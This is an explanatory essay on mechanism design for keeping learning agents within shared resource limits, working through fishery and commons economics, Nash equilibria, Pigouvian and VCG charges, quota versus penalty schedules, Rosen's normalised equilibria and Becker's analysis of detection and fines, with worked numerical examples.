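# Designing penalties that keep learning agents within shared resource limits

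## The problem: a shared limit and agents that learn

A common-pool resource is one that many users draw on at once, such as a fishery, a groundwater basin, a pasture or an irrigation canal. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, give it two defining features: what one user takes is unavailable to the others, and excluding users is very expensive. A computing cluster with thousands of customers has the first feature, but its owner can exclude users far more cheaply than a coastal state can keep fishing boats out of its waters.

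Users who consider only their own returns tend to take more from a shared resource than it can bear. A designer usually cannot choose for them, but can penalize use through a charge per unit, a fine for exceeding a limit, or a period of exclusion. The *penalty schedule* sets the penalty an agent receives at each level of use. The *shared limit*, C, is the total use per round that the resource can bear; X is the agents' actual total use; and *overuse* is the amount by which X exceeds C. Because the agents learn, a schedule that holds them to the limit in the first week may fail in the tenth, once they have found which choices bring them higher returns.

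### Why users take too much

*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) gave the economic argument its classic form. The argument grew out of Gordon's 1951 survey of the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, Canada, where he found that landings had not risen in years while the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset et al., 2024) reconstructs how he got from the survey to a theory. A fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery looks at the average catch per boat, because that is roughly what he will get. He ignores how much his boat adds to the fleet's total catch, which is less because other boats would have caught some of his fish.

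Suppose ten boats land 10 tonnes each, and an eleventh lowers the average to 9.5. The fleet now lands 104.5 tonnes, only 4.5 more than before. If running a boat costs the equivalent of 7 tonnes, the eleventh boat makes a profit, but the fleet as a whole is 2.5 tonnes worse off. Boats keep arriving until the average catch just covers the cost of a boat. By then the fishery's whole surplus over costs, its *rent*, has gone. Gordon traced most of what people call depletion or overexploitation at sea to this loss of rent.

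The textbook version of the model adds an equation for how fish stocks regrow. According to Li and colleagues, revenue then follows a parabola as fishing effort rises, while cost follows a straight line. Profit falls to zero where the two cross and is highest at half that effort, so open access draws exactly twice the effort that would earn the most profit.

In 1968 the ecologist Hardin, in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, applied the same logic to a pasture. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain close to +1. The overgrazing causes a loss of −1, but he bears only a fraction of it because all the herdsmen share it. He adds another animal, everyone else does the same, and the pasture fails. Hardin thought this was inevitable wherever access was unrestricted.

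In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), the political scientist Ostrom set out evidence that many communities govern their commons without an outside authority. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and coded the few that recorded enough about the users, their rules and the state of the resource. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems in the set, and 18 of those performed well. Among 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Researchers had picked these cases to write up, so 18 in 25 is weak evidence of how often commons succeed in general, but it is enough to show that overuse is not inescapable.

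Ostrom also found that users who do not know one another and cannot communicate effectively behave much as the pessimists predicted. Software agents that have different owners and no way to communicate seem much more like those users than like a village of irrigators. The self-organised communities also all monitored use and punished rule-breakers, so Ostrom's correction to Hardin is mostly about who can set the penalties, and much less about whether a commons needs them.

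### Ten agents and a limit of 100

In economics, a *game* describes who acts, what each can do, what each observes when choosing, and what each gains or loses from everyone's combined choices. The running example here has ten agents and a shared limit of C = 100 units a round. Each agent gets a benefit of 20x − x²/2 from using x units, so the next unit is worth 20 − x to it.

With no penalty, an agent keeps using the resource until another unit adds no benefit. This happens at x = 20, where its total benefit is 400 − 200 = 200. Ten agents then use 200 units, twice the limit. To stay within the limit on equal shares, each would have to stop at 10, for a benefit of 200 − 50 = 150. Halving its use reduces an agent's benefit by only a quarter, but a self-interested agent does not give up that 50.

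Twenty units each is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. In symbols, uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative xᵢ′, where uᵢ is agent i's payoff, xᵢ is its choice, and x₋ᵢ is the other agents' choices.

Overuse must hurt someone, or there would be no reason for a limit. Suppose each unit of use over the limit does 10 units of damage, shared equally by the ten agents. An agent then bears 1 of every 10 units of damage it causes. The other 9 are an *externality*, harm that falls on others. The agent stops where the next unit of use is worth 1 to it, at 19 instead of 20, so total use falls only from 200 to 190. Each agent ends up with 199.5 in benefit less 90 in damage, or 109.5, when each could have had 150 at the limit. Li and colleagues state the general rule that each of N users takes account of only 1/N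 of the harm, so the incentive to hold back shrinks as the group grows.

A penalty has to charge agents for the damage their payoffs leave out. In the plain example, their payoffs leave out all of it, and a charge of 10 per unit (the *shadow price* of the limit) brings each agent down to 10 units.

### Three kinds of limit

"No more than 100" can mean three different things, and a penalty that works for one of them can fail badly for another.

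A *capacity* is a limit that has to hold in every round. If a server fails above 100 units, a round with use of 150 causes an outage, and an idle round afterwards does not undo it. The designer needs a guarantee that X ≤ C in every round, or in all but a small, stated share of rounds.

A *budget* has to hold on average, like a yearly allowance for emissions. If the budget is 100 per round, agents that use 150 and 50 in alternate rounds meet it exactly, though they would overload a capacity of 100 every second round. Agents meet a budget in the long run if their *cumulative overuse*, the running sum of use minus the limit, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

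A *stock* regrows, but it can collapse. In Li and colleagues' model, the stock regrows by rB(1 − B/K) each round, where B is the current stock, K is the most the environment can carry, and r is the growth rate. Regrowth is greatest when the stock is half of K. If K is 1,000 and r is 0.4, a stock of 500 regrows by 100 each round, so the ten agents can together take 100 each round indefinitely.

Suppose the ten agents now have a single round without a penalty, in which they take 200. The stock drops to 400, where it regrows by only 96. Even if all ten comply perfectly from then on and take exactly 100 a round, the stock shrinks, slowly and then quickly, and runs out in the twenty-second round of compliance. Cumulative overuse never rises above 100 units, which would count as a success under a budget. For a stock, the penalty has to guarantee that the stock never falls below a level from which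 it can recover, and the limit has to come down when the stock does.

Agents can reach an equilibrium and still exhaust the shared resource. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several greedy populations that draw on a resource which one responsible population restores. If total greedy extraction exceeds the restoration rate, the resource collapses. Infinitely many of these collapses are Nash equilibria, because a population cannot save the resource by holding back when the others already extract too much. The same game has a symmetric equilibrium in which, for some parameter values, the resource survives even with many greedy populations. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start and how they learn.

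### What agents observe and how they change

Guarantees about penalties always assume something about the agents, and the assumptions differ a great deal.

The simplest is a *best-responding* agent, which in each round picks the use that gives it the highest payoff, given the charge and the others' choices. It has to observe a lot. For instance, Vahmian and Paarporn assume that every decision-maker sees total extraction and what each of the others extracts. In the running example the calculation is easy, because an agent facing a charge of p per unit moves at once to 20 − p. The agent makes no mistakes and needs no practice, which makes proofs easier.

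A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. After each round it observes what its own action earned and, in some versions, what the alternatives would have earned, and it shifts gradually towards actions with a better record. If uₜ(x) is the payoff from action x in round t and xₜ is the action it took, the definition requires

(1/T) · [maxₓ Σ uₜ(x) − Σ uₜ(xₜ)]

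to fall to zero, or below it, as the number of rounds T grows. This is a statement about averages and leaves any particular round open. It therefore suits a budget much better than a capacity.

A *reinforcement learner* need not start with a model of the game. It tries actions, observes the rewards and comes to favour actions that have brought reward. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put a group of these agents in a simulated orchard, where apples regrow faster when more unpicked apples are nearby and never regrow in a bare patch. Each agent observed only a small window of the map and its own reward. A neural network estimated the long-run value of each action, and the agent took the highest-valued one, except when it tried an action at random.

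For about 900 episodes the orchard stayed healthy, mainly because the agents were bad at picking. Once they improved, they stripped the trees, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its old level. It recovered because the agents had learned to hit one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps, which left fewer pickers at any one time. Restraint had little to do with it. These networks were small by present standards, but they show how a test of a penalty can mislead. A designer who had tested one on these agents for 900 episodes would have seen a healthy stock and credited the penalty.

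A *language-model agent* observes text: its instructions, a record of earlier rounds, perhaps messages from other agents, and the penalty schedule if it is in the prompt. It can therefore respond to a fine it has read about but never paid. During a task, the trained weights usually stay fixed, and the agent's behaviour changes because the text changes. Larger changes come when a developer retrains or replaces the model. Nothing in how the agent works ensures that it best-responds or that its regret vanishes, so results proved for agents with either property are only hypotheses about language-model agents.

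### Penalty or hard stop

A designer who distrusts these assumptions can prevent overuse instead of penalizing it. A *quota* caps what each agent may use, a *throttle* slows its requests, and an *admission check* refuses any request that would take the total above C. An enforced cap on the total works whether or not the agents respond sensibly to a penalty, which is a large advantage while they are still learning.

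In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Weitzman pointed out that a designer with full knowledge can get the same result with a penalty or a quota. In the running example, a charge of 10 and a quota of 10 both lead each agent to use 10 units. The results differ when the designer is unsure how much use is worth to the agents.

Suppose each agent is equally likely to value its first unit at about 22 or 18, and the designer cannot tell which. Under a quota of 10 units, an agent's benefit averages 150. Under a charge of 10 per unit, agents with the higher value use 12 units and the others use 8, so the average benefit is 152, not counting the charge. With ten agents, the charge raises the total benefit by 20 a round on average, because more units go to the agents that value them more.

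In return, the designer loses control of the total. If the agents vary independently, total use exceeds 100 in about 38% of rounds, mostly by a little. If one event moves them all together, total use is 120 half the time and 80 the other half. Suppose a miss of d units in either direction does (b/2)d² of harm, where b measures how sharply the harm curves. The expected harm per round is then 20b if the agents vary independently and 200b if they move together. The charge therefore beats the quota when b is below 1 if the agents vary independently, but only when b is below 0.1 if they move together.

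This is a simple case of Weitzman's result. Other things being equal, setting quantities works better than setting prices exactly when the value of hitting the total curves more sharply than the users' own stakes do. Having more independent users strengthens the case for prices. Weitzman's example was a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but possibly too few of them.

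A capacity calls for a hard stop because the harm jumps from nothing to an outage at the limit. With a budget, small misses largely cancel out, so a charge is usually better. For a stock, a charge works while there is plenty left, but a hard stop is safer close to the point of no return.

Practical matters can outweigh all of this. Weitzman noted that prices start at a disadvantage where measuring the exact amount is hard and a pass-or-fail test is easy. He also assumed that the designer cannot change a decision for some time. His argument would no longer apply if the designer could revise the charge continually and users responded at once, so a charge that changes every round weakens the case for quotas, but only if the agents adjust before the damage is done. Designers can also combine prices and quotas. Where the supply is fixed and known, Weitzman preferred ration tickets that users can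 resell, which hold the total while letting the units go to whoever values them most. A charge backed by an admission check is another combination, and probably the more natural one for computing capacity.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already faced this choice with AI agents. It sells subscriptions at a flat monthly rate, so a request within the plan's usage limits costs a subscriber nothing extra, much like the next unit in the running example before any penalty. Subscribers had connected their plans to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running autonomous agents. From 4 April 2026, subscriptions no longer covered that use, and Anthropic billed it on a pay-as-you-go basis. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that the change raised some users' costs up to fifty-fold.

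In an email to customers, which a user posted as *Anthropic no longer allowing Claude Code subscriptions to use OpenClaw*, the company attributed the change to "an outsized strain on our systems". The Decoder (2026) concluded that flat rates and agents that run nonstop do not go together. Limited capacity is the company's own explanation, and it may have other reasons to prefer charging by usage.

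Anthropic kept a hard cap on the use that its subscriptions still covered in each five-hour window, and the cap was tighter at peak hours for some plans. It later signed for more than 300 megawatts of new computing capacity at a SpaceX data centre. It then doubled the five-hour caps for its coding tool and dropped the peak-hours reduction, as it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The new capacity had raised the shared limit, and keeping the old caps would have left the new machines partly idle.

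## Setting the size and shape of the penalty

Suppose for now that the designer sees exactly how much each agent uses. (If some overuse escapes notice, agents discount the penalty by their chance of getting away with it, and the penalty has to be larger.)

In the running example, an agent facing a charge of p per unit picks the x that maximizes 20x − x²/2 − px. The next unit adds 20 − x in benefit and p in charges, so the agent stops at x = 20 − p. Ten agents use a total of 200 − 10p units, which equals the shared limit of 100 when p is 10, so the limit's shadow price is 10.

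A planner who could hand out the units directly would arrive at the same number. With C units to share, each agent gets C/10 and the total benefit is 20C − C²/20. One more unit of capacity adds 20 − C/10, which is 10 when C = 100. The shadow price, known in optimization as the *Lagrange multiplier* of the limit, is therefore also the value of extra capacity. If adding another unit a round costs less than 10, expanding the resource is better than restraining the agents.

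### Charging for the harm

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Pigou, makes people pay for the harm they do to others. It is calculated from the damage, whereas a shadow price is calculated from the limit, so the two can differ. In the version of the example where each unit over the limit does 10 units of damage and the agent responsible bears 1 of them, the tax is the other 9. It brings each agent down to 10 units, just as the shadow price does. If the damage were only 4 per unit, the tax would be 3.6 and the agents would use 160 units in total. That is the efficient amount if 4 is all the damage, but it is too much for a server that fails at 100.

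Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, write that a Pigouvian tax requires a central authority with enough information to price the harm fairly accurately and the power to make agents pay. A designer who does not know the agents' benefits similarly cannot calculate the shadow price, and has to find it by observing how resource use responds to the penalty.

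Another approach is to ask the agents. In a *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, each agent reports how much it values every possible allocation, and the designer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Under the usual version of the payment rule, agent i then pays

(the most the others could have had without i) − (what the others get with i present).

With a single item for sale, this rule becomes an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, since the runner-up would otherwise have had the item. In the running example, nine agents sharing 100 units would get 11.1 units each, for a total benefit of 1,444.4. When a tenth agent joins, the nine get 10 units each and their total benefit falls to 1,350, so the tenth agent pays the difference of 94.4.

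At the shadow price, the agent would have paid 100. Its VCG payment is lower because the other agents are well supplied when they give up the first units and value those at only 8.9, while the last unit is worth 10 to them. With a hundred agents and a limit of 1,000, the VCG payment is 99.5, so in a large population a flat charge at the shadow price nearly equals the harm each agent does.

The main attraction of VCG is that it rewards honest reporting. Ng and colleagues show that an agent's payoff after payment equals everyone's total value minus an amount that the agent's own report cannot change. The agent therefore does best when the designer maximizes the true total, which requires a true report. But VCG is harder to implement than a flat charge, which requires the designer to set only one number. Under VCG, the designer needs a full account of benefits from every agent, has to enforce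 the allocation it picks, and must be sure that no agent is reporting under several names.

### Four schedules for one quota

Suppose each agent has a quota of 10 units. The designer could penalize every unit an agent uses, penalize only the units above the quota, apply a fixed penalty to any agent that exceeds it, or apply a penalty that grows with the square of the excess.

A charge on every unit has to be exactly 10, because agents exceed the quota at a lower charge and leave capacity unused at a higher one.

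A charge on units above the quota of 10 must be at least 10 per unit, because the next unit is worth 10 to an agent at its quota. Any higher rate gives the same result, and agents that stay within their quota pay nothing.

A lump fine is the same however far an agent exceeds its quota. An agent at its quota has a benefit of 150, and one that ignores it has 200, so the fine has to be at least 50, and slightly more to break the tie. A smaller fine does not limit overuse at all, because an agent that has decided to pay a fine of 40 has no reason to stop at 11 or 12 units when the fine is the same at 20.

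A lump fine lacks *marginal deterrence*, which requires the penalty to grow with each further step an agent takes after breaking the rule. This matters even when the fine is large enough for ordinary rounds. Suppose an agent has a job that it cannot drop and that needs 12 units, 2 more than its quota. Under a charge of 10 per unit above the quota, it uses 12 units and pays 20. Under a lump fine of 60, it pays the same amount however far it exceeds the quota, so it has no reason to stop at 12 and uses 20.

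By contrast, the quadratic penalty, κ(x − 10)²/2 for use above 10, is mild near the quota and severe far from it. An agent stops where 20 − x = κ(x − 10), which gives x = 10 + 10/(1 + κ). Use is 15 at κ = 1, 11 at κ = 9 and 10.1 at κ = 99. Use never falls all the way to 10, because at the quota a small increase in use adds almost no penalty and is still worth 10 per unit.

| Schedule | Size needed to hold an agent at 10 | Paid at 10 units | Use if a fifth too small | Use if a fifth too large |
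|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on every unit | exactly 10 | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| Charge above the quota | 10 or more | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Lump fine above the quota | 50 or more | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Quadratic above the quota | no finite κ is enough | 0 | – | – |

The quadratic schedule is still useful because it penalizes small accidental overshoots lightly. At κ = 9, an agent that overshoots by a tenth of a unit receives a penalty of 0.045, while a lump fine would be 50 or more. The designer can also start the penalty below the intended quota. With κ = 9 and a starting point of 8.9 units, agents settle at 10, though choosing that starting point requires some knowledge of their benefits.

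### Exact and inexact penalties

Mathematicians call a penalty *exact* if some finite size of it gives the same solution as the rule it replaces, and every larger size does too. An *inexact* penalty reaches that solution only as its size goes to infinity. The charge above the quota and the lump fine are exact, and the quadratic is inexact. (The charge on every unit is neither, since making it larger pushes use below the quota.)

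Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, give a condition for a single decision-maker that says how large is large enough. Let L be the fastest rate at which the agent's payoff can change as its choice changes. Let r(x) measure how badly a choice breaks the rule, and suppose r(x) is always at least γ times the distance to the nearest permitted choice. Then a penalty of ρ·r(x) is exact whenever

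ρ > L/γ.

The penalty must rise faster than the payoff can. In the running example, an agent's benefit rises by at most 20 per unit, so L = 20. If r(x) counts the units above quota, then γ = 1 and the theorem requires a penalty rate above 20. A rate of 10 is enough in this example, because the benefit rises at 20 per unit only at zero use, well below the quota. The theorem gives a rate that is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest that works, which suits a designer who knows only that no unit is worth more than 20 to any agent. The quadratic penalty fails the condition because the square of a small enough excess is less than any fixed multiple of that excess.

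All this suggests a simple policy of penalizing use above the quota at a high rate. This is a good policy when the agents are identical and each has its own quota.

### Unequal agents

Suppose five agents now value the next unit at 24 − x and the other five at 16 − x. Without a penalty, each agent in the first group uses 24 units and each in the second uses 16, so total use is still 200. A quota of 10 units per agent gives each agent in the first group a benefit of 190 and each in the second 110, for a total benefit of 1,500.

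With a charge of 10 on every unit, the keener agents use 14 units each and the others use 6. Total use is again 100, but the total benefit is 1,580. Under equal quotas, the next unit was worth 14 to a keener agent and 6 to one of the others. The charge shifts use towards the keener agents until the next unit is worth the same to every agent, at which point no further shift can raise the total benefit.

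Penalties that enforce equal quotas also become harder to size, because they have to deter the keenest agent. The rate charged on use above the quota now has to be 14 instead of 10. At a rate of 10, the keener agents use 14 units each while the others stay at their quota, and total use is 120. The lump fine has to rise from 50 to 98. A fine of 60, which was more than enough before, leaves the keener agents at 24 units each and total use at 170.

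### A penalty on the total

The designer might prefer to drop individual quotas and act only when the total exceeds 100. Suppose every agent pays t for each unit of overuse, whoever caused it. (Each agent has to face the full rate. Splitting one charge among all ten would dilute it, just as sharing the damage did.)

For the identical agents, the only equilibrium at t = 10 is 10 units each. At t = 20, it is also an equilibrium for five agents to use 20 units each and five to use none. The agents with 20 units would gain nothing from using more, and an agent with none would incur a penalty of 20 for a unit worth at most 20. Total benefit is then 1,000, although 1,500 is possible. Any other split of the 100 units is also an equilibrium at t = 20 if no agent uses more than 20. Even at t = 12, any split that gives each agent between 8 and 20 units is an equilibrium.

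A high penalty rate is harmless when it applies to individual quotas. When it applies only to total use, the limit still holds, but each agent's share may depend on who claimed the resource first. A hard cap on the total has the same weakness because it acts like an infinite penalty rate.

Agents that share a resource limit face what economists and engineers call a *generalized Nash equilibrium problem*, in which what one agent may do depends on what the others are doing. Ba and Pang warn that exact penalties for each player's own problem do not necessarily combine into an exact penalty for the game. There can also be many equilibria, and the standard way to pick one goes back to Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). Rosen proved that an equilibrium exists in the games he studied, where each player's constraints and payoff may both depend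 on everyone's choices.

His selection uses shadow prices. At an unequal equilibrium, each agent has its own shadow price for the shared limit, which is what one more unit would be worth to it. In the split above, that price is 0 for agents with 20 units and 20 for agents with none. In a *normalised* equilibrium, the designer assigns each agent a positive weight rᵢ, and agent i's shadow price must equal λ/rᵢ, with the same λ for everyone. If the payoffs are suitably concave, each choice of weights gives exactly one such equilibrium.

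With equal weights, all agents face the same shadow price, and each uses 10 units in the running example. If five agents instead have a weight of 2 and the other five a weight of 1, those with the higher weight face a price of 6.7 and use 13.3 units each, while the others face a price of 13.3 and use 6.7 units each. Total use stays within the limit, but the total benefit falls to 1,444.

Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth, tightness of a common…*, treat the weights as a political instrument. They study a national cap on emissions in Belgium, where around 2000 Flanders produced 57% of value added and used 61% of the energy, while Wallonia produced 24% and used 33%. By changing the weights, the government can shift the burden of the cap between the regions. It can then use the Lagrange multipliers as tax rates, and each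 region complies in its own interest. They stress that this works only if the equilibrium exists and is unique for the chosen weights, because otherwise the same taxes could lead the regions to a different outcome.

*How to use Rosen's normalised equilibrium to enforce a socially desirable Pareto efficient solution* makes a similar proposal. The regulator uses the multiplier to set a threatened penalty, and the agents then play an ordinary game without a shared constraint. For ten agents with separate benefits, the simplest version is a charge of λ on every unit. Each agent can then work out how much to use without knowing what the others do, and the unequal equilibria disappear.

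Most engineering work uses equal weights, which give a *variational equilibrium*. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, note a practical advantage of this choice, which is that breaking the limit carries one well-defined penalty because the multiplier is the same for all players. Ba and Pang accept that a variational equilibrium is easier to compute but doubt that it always has a clear advantage over other equilibria. It does have one in the running example, where each agent's benefit depends only on its own use, so a single shadow price maximizes the total benefit. If agents also affect one another in other ways, equal shadow prices no longer guarantee the maximum total. A designer who cares how the resource is divided may also have good reasons for unequal weights.

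*A differential environmental game with coupling constraints* (2009) considers two players who face a common environmental target at the end of a fixed period. In a one-off game, suitable use of Rosen's equilibrium can produce the outcome the players would have chosen by cooperating. The paper shows that this does not hold when the game unfolds over time, and proposes a tax mechanism instead. A designer protecting a stock such as a fishery or an aquifer therefore cannot assume that the right price for a single round is also the right price to charge every year.

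### Thresholds in recent work

*Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications* (Yoshioka, Tsujimura and Tanaka, 2025) simulates a lump fine in a very large population. Each agent harvests between 0 and 1 unit of a common resource, and some agents value the harvest more than others. The benefit of harvesting falls as average use rises. In one version, agents drift towards actions that currently have above-average payoffs, and in another they also look ahead. Without a penalty, agents who value the harvest more tend towards harvesting the full unit, while the rest tend towards harvesting nothing. The split is sharpest when agents look far ahead.

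The researchers then fined any agent that took three-quarters of a unit or more. A fine of 0.2 changed little. Fines of 1 and 5 reduced the number of agents at full exploitation, and when the fine was large enough, the population clustered around the cut-off. The reasoning about lump fines explains this pattern. If average use were one half, the keenest agents in this model would gain 2 by moving from three-quarters of a unit to a whole one, which is ten times the smallest fine but less than half the largest.

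Bunching helps only if the cut-off is in the right place. The fine caps what each agent takes, but a population crowded just under the cap may still take too much in total. The results are also purely computational. The paper's existence and uniqueness proofs require payoffs to change continuously, which a lump fine prevents, and Yoshioka and colleagues say the theory for such cases is still open.

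In computer networks, a designer can discourage overuse of a congested resource by slowing it down. *Coordination mechanisms* do this with rules set before the designer knows how much traffic will arrive. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Without intervention, everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it. Splitting the drivers evenly gives the lowest average time, 45 minutes. To get this split, the designer can slow the second road to 2x hours whenever more than half the drivers use it. With exactly half on it, the trip takes 30 minutes, but one more driver would raise that to just over an hour, so nobody on the first road gains by switching. The drivers therefore stay evenly split and never experience the extra delay.

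*Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to general networks. Its mechanism uses a prediction of demand, which may be wrong, to set a target load for each resource. It leaves delays unchanged up to that load and makes them jump once the load exceeds it. The jump is necessary because, as earlier work showed, smooth increases bring no improvement when a delay is a real loss rather than a payment to someone else.

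How large the penalty's jump should be depends on how much the designer trusts the prediction. Suppose costs rise linearly with load, traffic consists of many tiny users, and the designer multiplies the load-dependent part of the cost by a factor m between 1 and 2. At m = 2, an accurate prediction gives an equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost, but if the prediction is badly wrong, the worst equilibrium is only guaranteed to cost at most 4 times that minimum. At m = 1.5, the figures are about 1.07 times the minimum for an accurate prediction and 2.25 times for a badly wrong one. With no mechanism, the worst case is 4/3 times the minimum.

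Two negative results in the same paper limit any mechanism of this kind. If *every* equilibrium must be optimal when the prediction is right, no bound holds when it is wrong. And in most networks, a mechanism that is optimal under a perfect prediction loses all its advantage after an arbitrarily small error. Networks where all traffic shares one origin and one destination, like the two roads, are an exception. Real demand forecasts always contain some error, so a designer should give up perfect performance on the forecast and choose a milder jump.

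### Where the money goes

A charge of 10 on every unit takes 100 from each of the ten identical agents and leaves each with 50. In the version of the example with damage, unrestrained overuse left each with 109.5. If the designer keeps the money, the charge leaves the agents worse off than the overuse it was meant to prevent.

If the designer keeps the money from a penalty, it can still be used for something else. If the penalty is a delay, nobody benefits from it, and the total falls from 1,095 in the free-for-all to 500. This is a strong reason to apply non-monetary penalties only above a threshold, so that compliant agents never incur them.

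The designer can return the money to the agents, but some ways of doing so weaken the charge. If each agent gets back whatever it paid, the charge has no effect. If all ten share the revenue equally, each recovers a tenth of its own payment, so the effective charge is 9 and, in the case without damage, total use rises to 110. Dividing each agent's payment among the other nine avoids this, because no agent's use affects its own refund. The designer still pays out exactly what it collects.

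Tradable permits, like Weitzman's resellable ration tickets, do something similar. Ng and colleagues present them as the main alternative to a central price, since the designer doesn't have to work out the price. The outcome is efficient as long as trading is costless. If each of the unequal agents gets ten permits, the price settles at 10, and each keen agent buys four permits from one of the others. After the payment of 40, each keen agent has 198 and each seller has 118, which is 8 more than each would have under equal quotas that they cannot trade.

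Whether they would accept the scheme depends on how they would fare without it. Suppose each unit of overuse does 10 units of damage, shared equally. Without a scheme, the keen agents would end up with 197.5 and the others with 37.5. Permits would leave everyone better off, though the keen agents would gain only half a unit. Equal quotas without trade would leave the keen agents worse off than no scheme at all, so they would have reason to resist.

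In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) design a system in which a regulator taxes some agents and subsidizes others. The transfers always sum to zero, and no agent may end up worse off than at a baseline equilibrium. Otherwise, they argue, agents may leave. They derive transfers that steer agents to the best outcome that meets these conditions, provided there are more than two agents and their payoffs are suitably concave. A regulator willing to leave some agents worse off could sometimes achieve a better overall outcome.

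In Yan and colleagues' numerical examples, giving priority to one agent's welfare sometimes meant that nobody could gain. This is probably because transfers that sum to zero cannot increase the total payoff, so a regulator that shifts the outcome far enough towards one agent uses up the surplus over the baseline and has nothing left to distribute. They also note earlier results showing that in some games where agents have private information, no mechanism can simultaneously maximize welfare, balance its budget and leave every participant no worse off.

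VCG uses a weaker participation test, guaranteeing only that an agent ends up with at least zero if its values are never negative. In the unequal example, a low-value agent charged 10 per unit with no refund ends up with 18. That passes the test but is less than half of the 37.5 it would have had with no scheme. Zero is a sensible baseline for a computing cluster, where an agent that leaves loses access. But a fishing boat that leaves a voluntary scheme may go on fishing, so the scheme has to offer it at least as much as it can get outside.

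## Monitoring use and penalising on imperfect evidence

A designer rarely knows exactly how much each agent uses. It may be able to inspect only a few agents each round, its meters may be inaccurate, or it may see only the agents' total use.

The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that the designer notices an act of overuse and penalises it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave the standard account of how a low d weakens a penalty. Becker, an economist, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by any other use of their time. An agent that cares only about its average return compares the gain from overuse with the expected fine, so a fine of F deters it only if

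d × F ≥ gain.

At d = 0.2, penalties in the running example have to be five times as large as under perfect observation. The charge above quota rises from 10 to 50 per unit, and the lump fine rises from 50 to 250. An agent that uses 20 units then earns 200 in four rounds out of five and loses 50 in the fifth. It averages 150 per round, the same as it would earn by staying at its quota.

### Rare inspections and large fines

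If only the product of d and F matters, the designer can save money by inspecting less and fining more. Suppose an inspection costs 5. Checking all ten agents every round costs 50. Checking each with probability 0.2 costs 10 on average, and checking each with probability 0.01, with a lump fine of 5,000, costs 0.5. The fine costs society almost nothing, because someone else receives what the offender loses. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a detection probability close to zero and a very large fine. The same holds if they dislike risk.

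He also gave reasons not to go that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, which makes each conviction more expensive. People may object to ruining one offender while letting ninety-nine others off for the same act. Offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size.

The first obstacle with software agents is probably their ability to pay. Suppose an agent that overuses can lose only its benefit for the round, which is 200. A fine of 250 then takes only 200, so the expected fine is 40, which is less than the 50 the agent gains by overusing. If W is the most an agent can lose, the detection probability d must be at least 50/W to deter overuse, which is 0.25 here. Charging 50 for each unit above the quota does not help. Four excess units already bring the fine to 200, so the agent loses nothing more by taking another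 six and uses 20 units in total. A deposit that offenders forfeit would raise W, but it would also exclude agents that cannot afford one.

Large fines also magnify mistakes. If the designer wrongly penalises a compliant agent with probability w, compliance costs wF on average and overuse costs dF. Deterrence then requires

(d − w) × F ≥ 50.

Suppose the inspector has a 20% chance of penalising a violator each round (d = 0.2) and a 1% chance of penalising a compliant agent (w = 0.01). The fine needed to deter overuse is then 263, compared with 250 if compliant agents are never penalised, and a compliant agent loses an average of 2.6 a round. With w = 0.1, the fine has to be 500, and a compliant agent loses an average of 50 a round, a third of the benefit from its quota. If the inspector is as likely to penalise compliant agents as violators, no fine can deter overuse.

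Becker's rule also assumes that agents know the odds, but an agent that learns by trial and error learns about a fine only when it is fined. At d = 0.01, about 60% of agents that overuse the resource for 50 rounds would not be fined in that time. These agents learn to overuse, because overuse has earned them 200 and compliance 150. The others have paid 5,000 at least once and may avoid overuse for a long time afterwards. At d = 0.2, only about one agent in 70,000 would overuse the resource for 50 rounds without being fined.

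A formula that Becker used to measure unequal treatment of offenders shows how much slower learning becomes. The standard deviation of the penalty, divided by its mean, is √((1 − d)/d), which is 2 at d = 0.2 and about 10 at d = 0.01. The number of rounds of overuse an agent needs to estimate the average fine to a given relative accuracy grows with the square of this ratio, so it is about 25 times as large at d = 0.01 as at d = 0.2.

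Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment deters more than its severity, and he explained this by offenders' taste for risk. Learning agents could show the same pattern without that taste, because rare fines give them few examples to learn from. Publishing the penalty schedule may help language-model agents, which can read it. Other learners can learn much more easily from small, frequent fines than from large, rare ones.

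### A noisy meter

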